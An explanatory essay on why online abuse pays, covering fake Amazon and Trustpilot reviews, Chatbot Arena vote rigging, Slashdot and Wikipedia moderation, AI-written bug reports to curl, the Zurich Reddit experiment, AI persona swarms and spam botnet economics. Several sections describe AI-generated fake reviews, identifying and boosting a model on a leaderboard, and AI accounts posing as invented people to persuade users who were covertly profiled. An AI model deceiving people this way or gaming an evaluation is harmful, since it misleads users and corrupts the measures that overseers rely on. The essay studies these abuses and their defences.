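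UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports a study's later estimates that fake reviews raise unit sales by an average of 27.2% for the sellers who buy them and reduce honest sellers' sales by 4.4%. Honest sellers also suffer because shoppers know that fakes exist but can't tell which products have them. In the study's survey, people were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which many good products have earned, and reading the reviews didn't help them guess more accurately which products had fakes.

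This makes it hard to know what to tell shoppers. In Akesson and colleagues' experiment, a warning with tips on spotting fakes reduced the loss by 44%. Osborne (2026) argues in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. Both could be right, because the experiment's warning appeared at the top of the search page just as people were choosing, and few public campaigns can reach shoppers at that moment. If a warning works mainly by making people distrust all reviews, honest sellers may also lose some business.

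It is less clear whether fake reviews hurt Amazon, which earns a commission on the sales they generate. In their 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that the company would lose a little revenue if it eliminated fakes and the distrust they cause. In the 2025 version, they conclude that fakes ultimately harm the platform. The reversal suggests that the effect is small or depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In both versions, they find that Amazon has only a limited incentive to police reviews. According to UCLA Anderson Review, quietly deleting fakes is the worst policy for Amazon's short-run revenue, because the company loses the inflated sales without gaining trust. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

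### How many reviews are fake in 2026?

Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses, removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). It removed 4.5 million in 2024.

A platform can count only the fakes it catches. If Trustpilot caught two-thirds of them, for example, the true number would be 11.7 million, or about 17% of all reviews. The company also reports that automated systems caught more than 90% of the fakes, but this seems to be a share of the fakes it removed, so it doesn't show how many Trustpilot missed. The increase since 2024 could come from more cheating, better detection, or both.

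Estimates from outside the platforms can be much higher. Akesson and colleagues cite an analysis of 720 million Amazon reviews that classed about 42% as fake or unreliable. "Unreliable" is a broad category, and software that judges reviews from the outside makes mistakes. These numbers show that fakes are common, but they aren't precise enough to establish whether the true share on a given site is nearer 10% or 40%.

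Trustpilot warns that cheats are using AI to work on a larger scale, and a case in Singapore shows how. In September 2026 the country's competition and consumer regulator announced action against the owner of Reputifly, who had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including hair salons and funeral homes. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), the owner built an online dashboard that used AI to write new reviews based on a client's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews. The AI varied the style, added local details and small imperfections, and sometimes made the supposed customer sceptical at first, then won over. Clients could edit the text before it was posted.

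AI made the reviews cheap to write, but the owner still had to recruit people on the messaging service Telegram and pay them to post the reviews from accounts that looked like those of real customers. The packages cost between $139 and $219, and the service guaranteed to replace reviews that a platform removed, up to 30% of the number the client had bought. The owner presumably expected the platforms' filters to remove some reviews, and could still make a profit after replacing them.

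### What the law has changed

Fake reviews were often illegal before governments wrote specific rules about them. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against a company that had bought Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement, but the Facebook groups kept recruiting.

An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 specifically bans buying and selling fake reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation. If a fake review brought in $50 of profit, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the full penalty would cancel it out. But the FTC has to find the seller and collect the money. Sherry He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products had a seller in China.

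One way around this is to make platforms responsible, since they are easier to reach. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies that break these rules up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Google and Amazon gave the authority formal commitments in 2025 to act against businesses that use fake reviews. Osborne recommends similar duties for platforms in Canada, including social media sites where sellers recruit reviewers.

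In Singapore, the regulator relied more on embarrassment. The first phase of the investigation covered 47 businesses, and 45 admitted buying reviews. Those 45 agreed to find and remove the fakes, and to display a public apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. The other two refused the regulator's terms and remain under investigation. The owner of Reputifly agreed to stop selling reviews and to publish an apology. An apology in the shop window may deter a local hair salon, but it would matter little to an overseas seller who can open a new Amazon account under another name.

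It is too early to say whether the new laws have reduced cheating. Trustpilot's removal figures cover 2025, the first full year of the US rule, but they can't show whether cheating fell.

### Votes on AI models

AI companies also compete for a public score. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so companies have a reason to want extra votes.

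Although the site hides the models' names until after the vote, an attacker can still favour one by recognising its writing style. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

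*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in match-ups between other models. Any one model appears in only about 1% of match-ups, so most of an attacker's visits would be wasted if only votes on the favoured model counted. But the formula calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models changes how much the favoured model's past wins and losses against them are worth. In tests that used about 1.7 million real past votes, hundreds of carefully chosen new votes were enough to raise a model's rank. Both teams worked offline, so their results show that the ranking was vulnerable, but not that anyone had rigged it.

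The site already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect bots. Its developers, working with Huang, Nasr and colleagues, began adding logins and puzzles to tell people from programs. These measures make an attack more expensive because each batch of votes now needs another account that looks genuine.

Measures against fake votes do not stop a company from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Scores contain some random error, so the best of many scores will tend to be too high. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The Llama 4 version that Meta promoted with its high ranking was also different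 from the one it released to the public. LMArena responded by tightening its policies and adding the public version to the ranking, where it placed much lower.

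## What happens when anyone can post, edit or submit work?

Forums, wikis and volunteer software projects are shorter on people's time than on money. People read only some of the comments on a news story, and someone has to read a proposed change to a program before accepting it. An attacker can use up that time without deceiving anyone, and many programmers found in 2026 that a crowd of honest contributors can too.

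### Slashdot: rating comments, then rating the raters

Slashdot is a technology news site that had about a third of a million visitors a day in 2003, when a typical story drew 257 comments. Anyone could comment, even anonymously, and the site kept bad comments but let readers hide them. It began with a few hand-picked moderators. By the time of *Slashdot Moderation* (1999), a guide by its founder, who wrote as CmdrTaco, almost any regular user could do the job. It worked like this:

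1. A comment starts with a score of +1, or 0 if the author is anonymous, on a scale from −1 to +5. Authors with a very good or bad record start higher or lower. Slashdot calls this record "karma", and it depends mostly on how moderators have rated the author's earlier comments.
2. The site gives some users with high karma five moderation points each, which expire after three days. A point moves one comment up or down by one, and the moderator has to pick a reason, such as "Insightful" or "Troll".
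3. Other users look at a sample of these ratings and mark each as fair or unfair. This is metamoderation. Moderators who get many "unfair" marks can lose karma, and with it the chance to moderate.
4. Readers choose the lowest score they want to see. The default setting showed new threads at +1 or above and replies at +4 or above.

These rules slow Sybil attacks. Someone who opens twenty accounts gets no moderation points on any of them until that account has earned karma. Slashdot also bars the newest 7.5% of accounts from metamoderating, according to *Moderation and Metamoderation*.

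In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick analysed two months of Slashdot logs from 2003, covering 489,948 comments. About 24,000 users shared the moderating, and paid staff did only 2.4% of it. Metamoderators agreed with 92% of the ratings, but with only 77% of the negative ones. Because moderators and metamoderators came from the same community, the high overall agreement doesn't show that unpopular opinions were rated fairly. Later systems such as Community Notes, on the social network X, try to deal with this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree.

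The bigger problem was that moderation was slow. Half of a typical story's comments arrived within three hours, but more than 40% of the comments that eventually reached a score of +4 took longer than that to get there. Moderators rated 59% of the earliest fifth of comments and only 7% of the latest fifth. They also left many mistakes in place. When at least two-thirds of metamoderators thought a negative rating was unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40% of the time, perhaps because a low score hides a comment from moderators as well as readers.

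Karma may also have been easy to earn. TurnKey Linux's *An experiment* describes a test in which the author wrote seven posts designed to please moderators. Six reached +5, and the author's karma rose from neutral to excellent in 48 hours. This was one person's test, but its finding that early posts had an advantage is consistent with the logs.

### Wikipedia: making damage easy to undo

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and checks them afterwards. It can do this because the software keeps every earlier version of a page. If a vandal replaces an article with insults, any reader can restore the previous version from the revision history in a few clicks, which often takes less effort than the vandalism did.

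Someone still has to notice the damage, so editors keep watchlists that show recent changes to the pages they care about, and programs check new edits across the whole site. An administrator wrote the first of these vandal-fighting bots in 2006, after a group of users added references to Squidward, a cartoon character, to articles all over the encyclopedia. The bot searched new edits for simple text patterns and removed the damage.

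Its successor, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that it undid more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. The bot handles only the most obvious cases. Volunteers deal with much of the rest using tools such as Huggle, which lines up suspicious edits for a person to accept or reject with a single click.

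ClueBot NG, a bot that undoes bad edits on Wikipedia, makes repair faster, but the site can manage without it for a while. The bot broke down four times in the first half of 2011, and *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compares those periods with normal ones. Without the bot, bad edits took almost twice as long to undo, but people eventually removed the damage.

The five-second figure covers only vandalism the bot caught. Plausible lies on pages few people watch can last much longer. In 2005 a false biography linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed up for about four months. Wikipedia responded with stricter rules on unsourced claims about living people.

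### How the defences drove away good newcomers

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences against vandalism were partly responsible. Newcomers might also have become worse, in which case more rejections would mean that the defences were working.

The researchers took random samples of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Experienced volunteers judged each newcomer's first edits without seeing their dates. The researchers counted newcomers as desirable if they were trying to help, even if their edits weren't good enough to keep. They counted newcomers as surviving if they edited again between two and six months after their first session.

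| | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable newcomers with an edit undone in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Desirable newcomers who survived | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The share of newcomers who were desirable stayed at roughly 80% from 2006 on, so a drop in quality doesn't explain the change. Desirable newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session had about 40% lower odds of surviving. The odds were lower still if the person who undid the edit had used one of the automated tools, though that estimate is based on few cases.

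Newcomers who questioned the removal of their edits also rarely got a reply from people using these tools, and never from the major bots. By custom, a Wikipedia editor whose change has been undone can raise it on the article's discussion page, and the editor who undid it should reply. People who had undone the edit by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while Huggle users replied 7% of the time. Even though the bots didn't reply, 918 new editors tried to start a discussion with one.

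Rejected first edits can directly explain only a small part of the fall in survival. The share of desirable newcomers who had an edit undone rose by 12 percentage points, and at the 2006 survival rate about a quarter of those extra newcomers would have stayed. Losing all of that quarter would lower survival by about 3 percentage points, but it fell by 14. Deleted articles, rejections after the first session and a growing body of rules may have contributed, and some of the decline may have been unrelated to the defences.

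Later research supports the general finding. *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) repeated what it could of the analysis on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia. There too, newcomers whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay, and rules became harder to change as the wikis aged.

Friendlier treatment seems to help. In 2012 Wikipedia opened the Teahouse, where newcomers can ask experienced editors questions. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a pilot project for supporting new editors. In a controlled experiment, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) found that newcomers invited to the Teahouse were more likely to keep editing. Sending an invitation takes little work, but answering questions uses some of the volunteer time that the automated tools had saved.

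### The flood of reports to curl

Wikipedia can publish first and check later because a bad edit usually does little harm before someone removes it. Software projects have to check first because a bad change can break other people's computers. Reports of security flaws are especially demanding to check, because a maintainer has to take each one seriously and often can't dismiss a false one without studying the code it describes.

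curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In April 2019 it began offering a bug bounty, which is a cash reward for anyone who reports a real security flaw. Over nearly seven years the programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, considered it a success until AI-written reports began to arrive in large numbers.

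After six years, Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports, of which 78 described real vulnerabilities and only 11 were obvious "AI slop". During 2025 the volume more than doubled, and most of the new reports were worthless. Some were long, confident descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg complained that bad reports from people were also increasing.

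| Period | Number of reports | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Low | About 15% |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double 2025 | 15% to 16% |

The project tried several defences. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the project asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because it would have kept out some people with real findings.

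At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards. Stenberg suspected that the money was attracting people who would submit anything on the chance of a payout. But other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, had seen no similar increase, so money can't be the whole explanation. Reports to curl fell sharply in February, but the drop may have had another cause, because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes, to the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub's system lacked features that the team needed, and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

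Then the reports became much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that slop was no longer a problem, although nearly every report now involved AI. When someone asked what curl had done to achieve this, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend.

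Better reports made the workload heavier. A maintainer can close a false report after showing it is wrong, but a real vulnerability also needs a fix, a search for when the flaw first appeared, and a public advisory. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them.

The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the team's best decision in a long while. One person emailed a report anyway. No emergency arose, though it was too early to rule out that attackers had found something during the pause. The pause gave the maintainers a rest but did not reduce the number of undiscovered flaws.

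Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Only serious flaws stay private until a fix is ready. Attackers have slightly longer to exploit the minor ones, which Stenberg accepts so that more people can share the work.

In November the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities from an automated scan that the project had signed up for. The maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that the other 4 were not bugs. The same scanner had earlier found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, so ignoring AI-written reports would have left users at risk. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had produced in total.

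In 2025 curl had an abuse problem, and a better filter would have helped. Since spring 2026, its small team has been unable to keep up with useful work from strangers. Filters, bans and fees can do little about that without turning away reports the project needs. More maintainers would help, as would tools that write reliable fixes, but many of the fixes suggested in Anthropic's reports still needed human work.

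### Accepting less from strangers

Other projects have limited who may contribute. In January 2026 the drawing-software company tldraw began automatically closing code changes proposed by outsiders. The next month Mitchell Hashimoto, creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project keep a list of people its trusted members have vouched for and block everyone else from submitting code. Members can also denounce someone, and projects can share their lists.

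Vouching makes whitewashing less useful, but it brings back Wikipedia's problem with newcomers. A skilled programmer who knows nobody on the project may give up before anyone sees their work. A vouched contributor can also still submit poor AI-written code, though they then have a reputation to lose.

arXiv, a site where scientists share papers before peer review, has tightened its rules too. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is a suitable scientific paper, but they don't referee it. In October 2025 the computer science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed them. AI had made such papers quick to write, since they need no new experiments, and the section was receiving hundreds of reviews a month. Ordinary research papers did not need prior review.

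The rule saves the moderators time by relying on work that referees have already done. But journals and conferences are short of referees too. The rule also delays good position papers, which are often most useful while a debate is still going on.

### Reddit's volunteers and the Zurich experiment

Reddit divides its site into thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. The person who creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and can appoint others. A new post first passes through automatic rules the moderators have written, which might hold posts from accounts less than a day old. Readers then vote it up or down and can report it. The moderators review the reported and held posts, and can remove a post or ban its author from the subreddit. Reddit's paid staff enforce the rules that apply to the whole site.

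A strict history forum run by experts can exist alongside a loose one for jokes. But moderators see little more than an account's name and public activity, so they judge people largely by what they write. Comments are now a much less reliable basis for that judgment because language models can write convincing ones.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit without asking anyone's permission. They chose r/changemyview, a subreddit with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts, more than 1,700 in all according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a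 trauma counsellor or a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reports that the researchers used a second AI to guess people's age, race, gender, location and politics from their posting histories, so that the replies could appeal to them.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action. The university stood by its approval of the study, but the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish their results.

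A draft had already circulated, and Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that it put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That result needs caution because a delta shows only that someone announced a change of mind, which may not last, and members of this subreddit come to have their views challenged. Some of the persuasion may have come from the invented life stories, which a dishonest person could also have told. The researchers also reviewed the comments before posting them, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes, so people were involved throughout.

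The evidence that AI comments can pass for human ones is stronger. The forum was well run, with detailed rules and many attentive readers, and the experiment lasted four months. But the 1,700 comments averaged only about 14 a day, spread over many accounts. A campaign large enough to dominate the forum would have been easier to spot.

### Swarms of AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) warns of much larger campaigns, run by groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent personalities, remember past conversations and work towards a shared goal. Earlier bots mostly repeated the same message, which made them easy to group together. A swarm could make the same point in hundreds of different voices, see which versions people respond to, and adjust. According to the paper, the greatest danger is false consensus.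 People often take their cue from what others seem to believe, so a swarm could sway them by making a fringe opinion look popular.

Parts of this already exist. The Zurich accounts had invented identities and adapted their arguments to each reader. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 accounts on Twitter, now X, that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious websites. The researchers found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals, such as a statement that it was an AI language model. A more careful operator would have deleted those, so researchers may be catching only the careless networks.

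There is much less evidence that such campaigns change what people believe. The Zurich experiment didn't test the main claim, because its accounts replied to people one at a time and did not try to create a false majority. Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election is a useful comparison, although people ran its accounts. Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from US Twitter users with the posts that had appeared in their feeds. One percent of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

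AI could make a campaign like that more persuasive, but better writing alone doesn't reach people who disagree. A swarm also needs accounts that survive the platform's checks and attract an audience, and language models have helped less with this than with writing. A small forum is more vulnerable than a national election. If thirty people usually take part in a discussion, ten patient fake members could change what the group appears to think, and its volunteer moderators would have little evidence to act on.

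## Why is attacking so often cheaper than defending?

Attackers who want money carry on for as long as an attack pays. Whether it pays depends on five quantities:

profit = N × (s × V − c) − F

N is the number of attempts, such as emails sent or fake reviews posted. The success rate s is the share of attempts that work, V is what the attacker earns from each success, and c is the cost of each attempt. F covers fixed costs, such as writing the software, which don't depend on N.

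If the average return from an attempt (s × V) is less than its cost (c), the attacker loses money by trying. If it is even slightly more, the attacker gains by making as many attempts as possible, which is one reason abuse so often comes in large volumes. The break-even success rate is c / V. An advertiser who spends 25 cents to post a letter and earns $50 from a sale needs one sale for every 200 letters to break even. If an email costs a hundredth of a cent to send, one sale for every 500,000 emails is enough.

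Defences work by changing one or more of these terms:

| Term | Defences that change it |
|---|---|
| N, attempts | Limits on how much one account can send or post |
| s, success rate | Spam filters, moderation, warnings to shoppers |
| V, value of a success | Deleting fake reviews quickly, cutting off a seller's payments |
| c, cost of an attempt | Fees, sign-up puzzles, phone checks, the risk of a fine |
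| F, fixed costs | Seizing a botnet's servers, which the owner then has to replace |

A spam filter can work well and still leave spamming profitable. Suppose it halves s, the fraction of messages that lead to a sale. If s × V, where V is the value of a sale, is still greater than c, the cost of sending a message, each message still makes money on average. The spammer then has to send twice as many messages to sell the same amount.

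### What one spam campaign earned

Spammers don't publish accounts, so outsiders long had to guess at these numbers. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured spam's success rate from inside a working botnet called Storm. Storm's owners ran a few master servers that issued instructions. Infected computers called proxies relayed the instructions to other infected computers, called workers, which sent the spam.

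Storm automatically turned infected machines into proxies if other computers could reach them from outside. The researchers therefore infected eight of their own virtual machines and waited for workers to connect. As instructions passed through these proxies, the researchers' software replaced the links in the spam. The workers sent the messages they would have sent anyway, but the links now led to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" led to an error page. The researchers counted each of those clicks as a sale.

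The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. Spammers usually worked on commission for the company that ran the shop and kept at most about half, or $3.93 per million. The retail price of sending spam was just under $80 per million, so anyone who hired a botnet for this campaign would have paid about 20 times what they earned.

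The Storm botnet kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. The most likely explanation, according to Kanich and colleagues, is that its owners were running the campaign themselves. The pharmacy spam went to almost the same mix of email domains as the spam that spread Storm to new computers, which only the owners had a reason to send. An extra million messages cost them almost nothing to send, so earning even $3.93 from them was worthwhile. The researchers guessed that the owners' main expense was paying two or three good programmers. The team had observed roughly 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest sold at the same rate all year, sales would have been about $3.5 million, with half going to the spammers.

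The owners also used spam to replace the machines they lost. In two other campaigns, fake greeting cards invited people to download a program, and the researchers substituted a harmless one, which ran on 541 computers. That suggests the whole botnet caused between 3,500 and 8,500 new infections a day.

Kanich and colleagues describe their result as a single data point and warn other researchers against applying its success rate elsewhere. With only 28 sales, chance could have produced anything from about 19 to 40. But even 40 sales would have earned only about $11 per million messages before the shop took its share, so bad luck can't explain the gap between earnings and the $80 price. That price is less certain, because it comes from anecdotal reports. The researchers also couldn't check whether the 28 customers would have paid.

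Filters account for much of the low success rate. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to the team's Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, and none did at Hotmail. But many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective filtering. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States, which the researchers attributed mainly to differences in filtering and in what people knew about spam. People with poor filters probably kept the spammers in business, while everyone else's providers had to keep blocking the same messages.

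### A small gain and a large loss

The attacker's formula leaves out the costs an attack imposes on other people. Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost people and companies in the United States almost $20 billion a year, counting both lost time and spending on filters and equipment. They put the worldwide sales of spammers and their merchants at about $200 million a year, based on research from inside botnets, including the Storm study. By these estimates, spam cost other people about $100 for every $1 it brought in.

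They compared this with other activities that harm bystanders. Car theft costs its victims between $7 and $30 for each $1 the thief gains, while pollution from driving costs other people 10 to 30 cents for each $1 of benefit to the driver. The spam estimate is rough because it depends on what an hour of somebody's time is worth. But it compares losses in one country with worldwide sales, and it counts all of those sales as gain without subtracting the spammers' expenses. Both choices make the ratio of losses to gains smaller.

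Such a large loss can persist because it is spread across so many people that no one loses enough to call the police. Suppose 1% of a million messages reach an inbox and each takes three seconds to delete. Together the recipients lose more than eight hours, worth about $167 at $20 an hour, so that a spammer and a shop can share $7.86. In principle, recipients could pay all the world's spammers $200 million a year to stop and still come out far ahead, but the payments would attract new spammers.

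Defenders can therefore sensibly spend more than attackers earn. Spending $10 to prevent $1 of spam revenue is worthwhile if the spam would have cost other people $100.

### Why defenders have more to do

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses an example to show how a weak attacker can beat a strong defender. A program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours, 10,000 times as many, will find about 10,000 bugs. That is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender misses the attacker's bug. (The paper says the defender finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of a match, but its stated figures produce 10,000 and 1%.)

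Extra layers of defence help, because an attempt has to get past all of them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes this as an "OR-of-ANDs" structure: an attacker needs only one route to work, but every step along that route has to succeed. If each of n checks independently misses an attempt with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through is:

1 − (1 − p^n)^N

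If a system has three independent checks that each miss 10% of attempts, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past all of them, but a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Doubling the checks to six cuts the chance of any success in a thousand attempts to 0.1%. Real checks are rarely independent, though. A hijacked account with a long honest history may get past several of them for the same reason, so extra layers usually add less protection than this calculation suggests.

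Attackers can also buy what they need from one another. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) lists some of the prices that spammers faced around 2010. A web domain could cost less than $1 in bulk. A thousand infected computers cost about $200 if they were in Western countries and $5 to $10 if they were in Asia. Hosting companies that ignored complaints charged as little as $30 a month. The businesses behind the online shops that spam advertised gave spammers ready-made websites. Defenders share tools too, including blocklists, but every forum and shop has its own software and customs, so its operator has to repeat some of the work.

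Sometimes the people who could stop an attack have little reason to. Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend it well.

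Botnets depend on a similar problem. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* treats an insecure computer on the internet as an externality, like smoke from a coal fire. Varian suggested charging the networks that attack traffic comes from, because they can pressure their customers.

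The sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook benefited from the same kind of gap, because Facebook hosted the groups but the fake reviews misled shoppers on Amazon. New laws that make platforms responsible for fake reviews are meant to shift some of the losses to companies that can act.

### Attackers need scale too

Most people online take few precautions, yet most come to no harm in a given year, so one weakness is not always enough to make someone a victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by looking at attackers who target millions of people at once. Such an attacker can't study each person's weakest point and has to make a profit on average.

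One of their examples is a bank account that anyone can get into if they know the name of the owner's dog. Suppose it costs 50 cents to find out each dog's name, and the name works for one account in 10,000, with $1,000 inside. Researching a million people would cost $500,000 and bring in $100,000, so the attacker would lose money overall despite getting into some accounts.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks whose cost barely depends on the number of victims, such as spam, from attacks that take effort for each victim. The second kind reaches far fewer people, so the attacker needs victims worth much more than average and some way to recognise them beforehand. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, concludes that many technically possible attacks are no threat to ordinary users because the attacks can't be profitable.

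This reasoning applies even better to abuse than to hacking, because a single spam message or fake vote is usually worth almost nothing, whereas an intruder may need to succeed only once. An operator can therefore let some abuse through, provided s × V stays below c. The argument is weaker for attackers who aren't after money.

### The banks behind the spam

Selling at scale also takes a business that can deliver goods and accept payment. Levchenko and colleagues traced spam through to delivery and payment, using nearly a billion web links that they and their partners collected from spam between August and October 2010. They visited the advertised sites, worked out which ones belonged to the same business, and placed more than 100 orders.

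A single sale through spam could involve many suppliers. In one case, the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. The link used a domain from a Russian registrar, the domain's name server was in China, and the shop's web server was in Brazil. The payment page came from a computer in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the money. The pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

Banks were the hardest link in this chain to replace. Three of them handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and one, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%. Few banks would knowingly accept such customers, and opening a new account took days or weeks. Domains and web hosting were much easier to replace. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer could buy new ones elsewhere within minutes.

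These shares apply only to medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software, the products studied. The team also assumed that every site run by the same business used the same bank, although its test orders largely supported this assumption.

Companies whose products the spammers were copying soon began to use this weakness. A drug or software maker would place a test order, see which bank took the payment, and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked 40 spam-supported sales programmes over two years to see what happened. Whenever a programme stopped using one of its merchant accounts, they checked how it handled the next order:

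| Next order | After accounts without complaints (185) | After accounts with complaints (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed the sellers to other banks and only slightly raised the share that could no longer take payments. But moving was expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky customer's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could lose that money too, sometimes more than $1 million. A complaint cost the brand owner little more than a test order, typically a few tens of dollars.

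The complaints hurt sellers of pirated software most. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 had no successful order afterwards. The sample is small, but messages from the sellers also suggest that the complaints hurt them. One programme told its spammers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon reported that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think this campaign worked because it covered every programme and pursued each new account the programmes opened.

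The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and they adapted. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a copy of their ID to keep out investigators placing test orders. Honest customers also disliked these checks, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Other pharmacies sold sildenafil instead of Viagra so that the trademark owner would have no grounds to complain. A growing number disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, which put their accounts at greater risk. In the formula, these tactics preserved V but lowered s or raised F.

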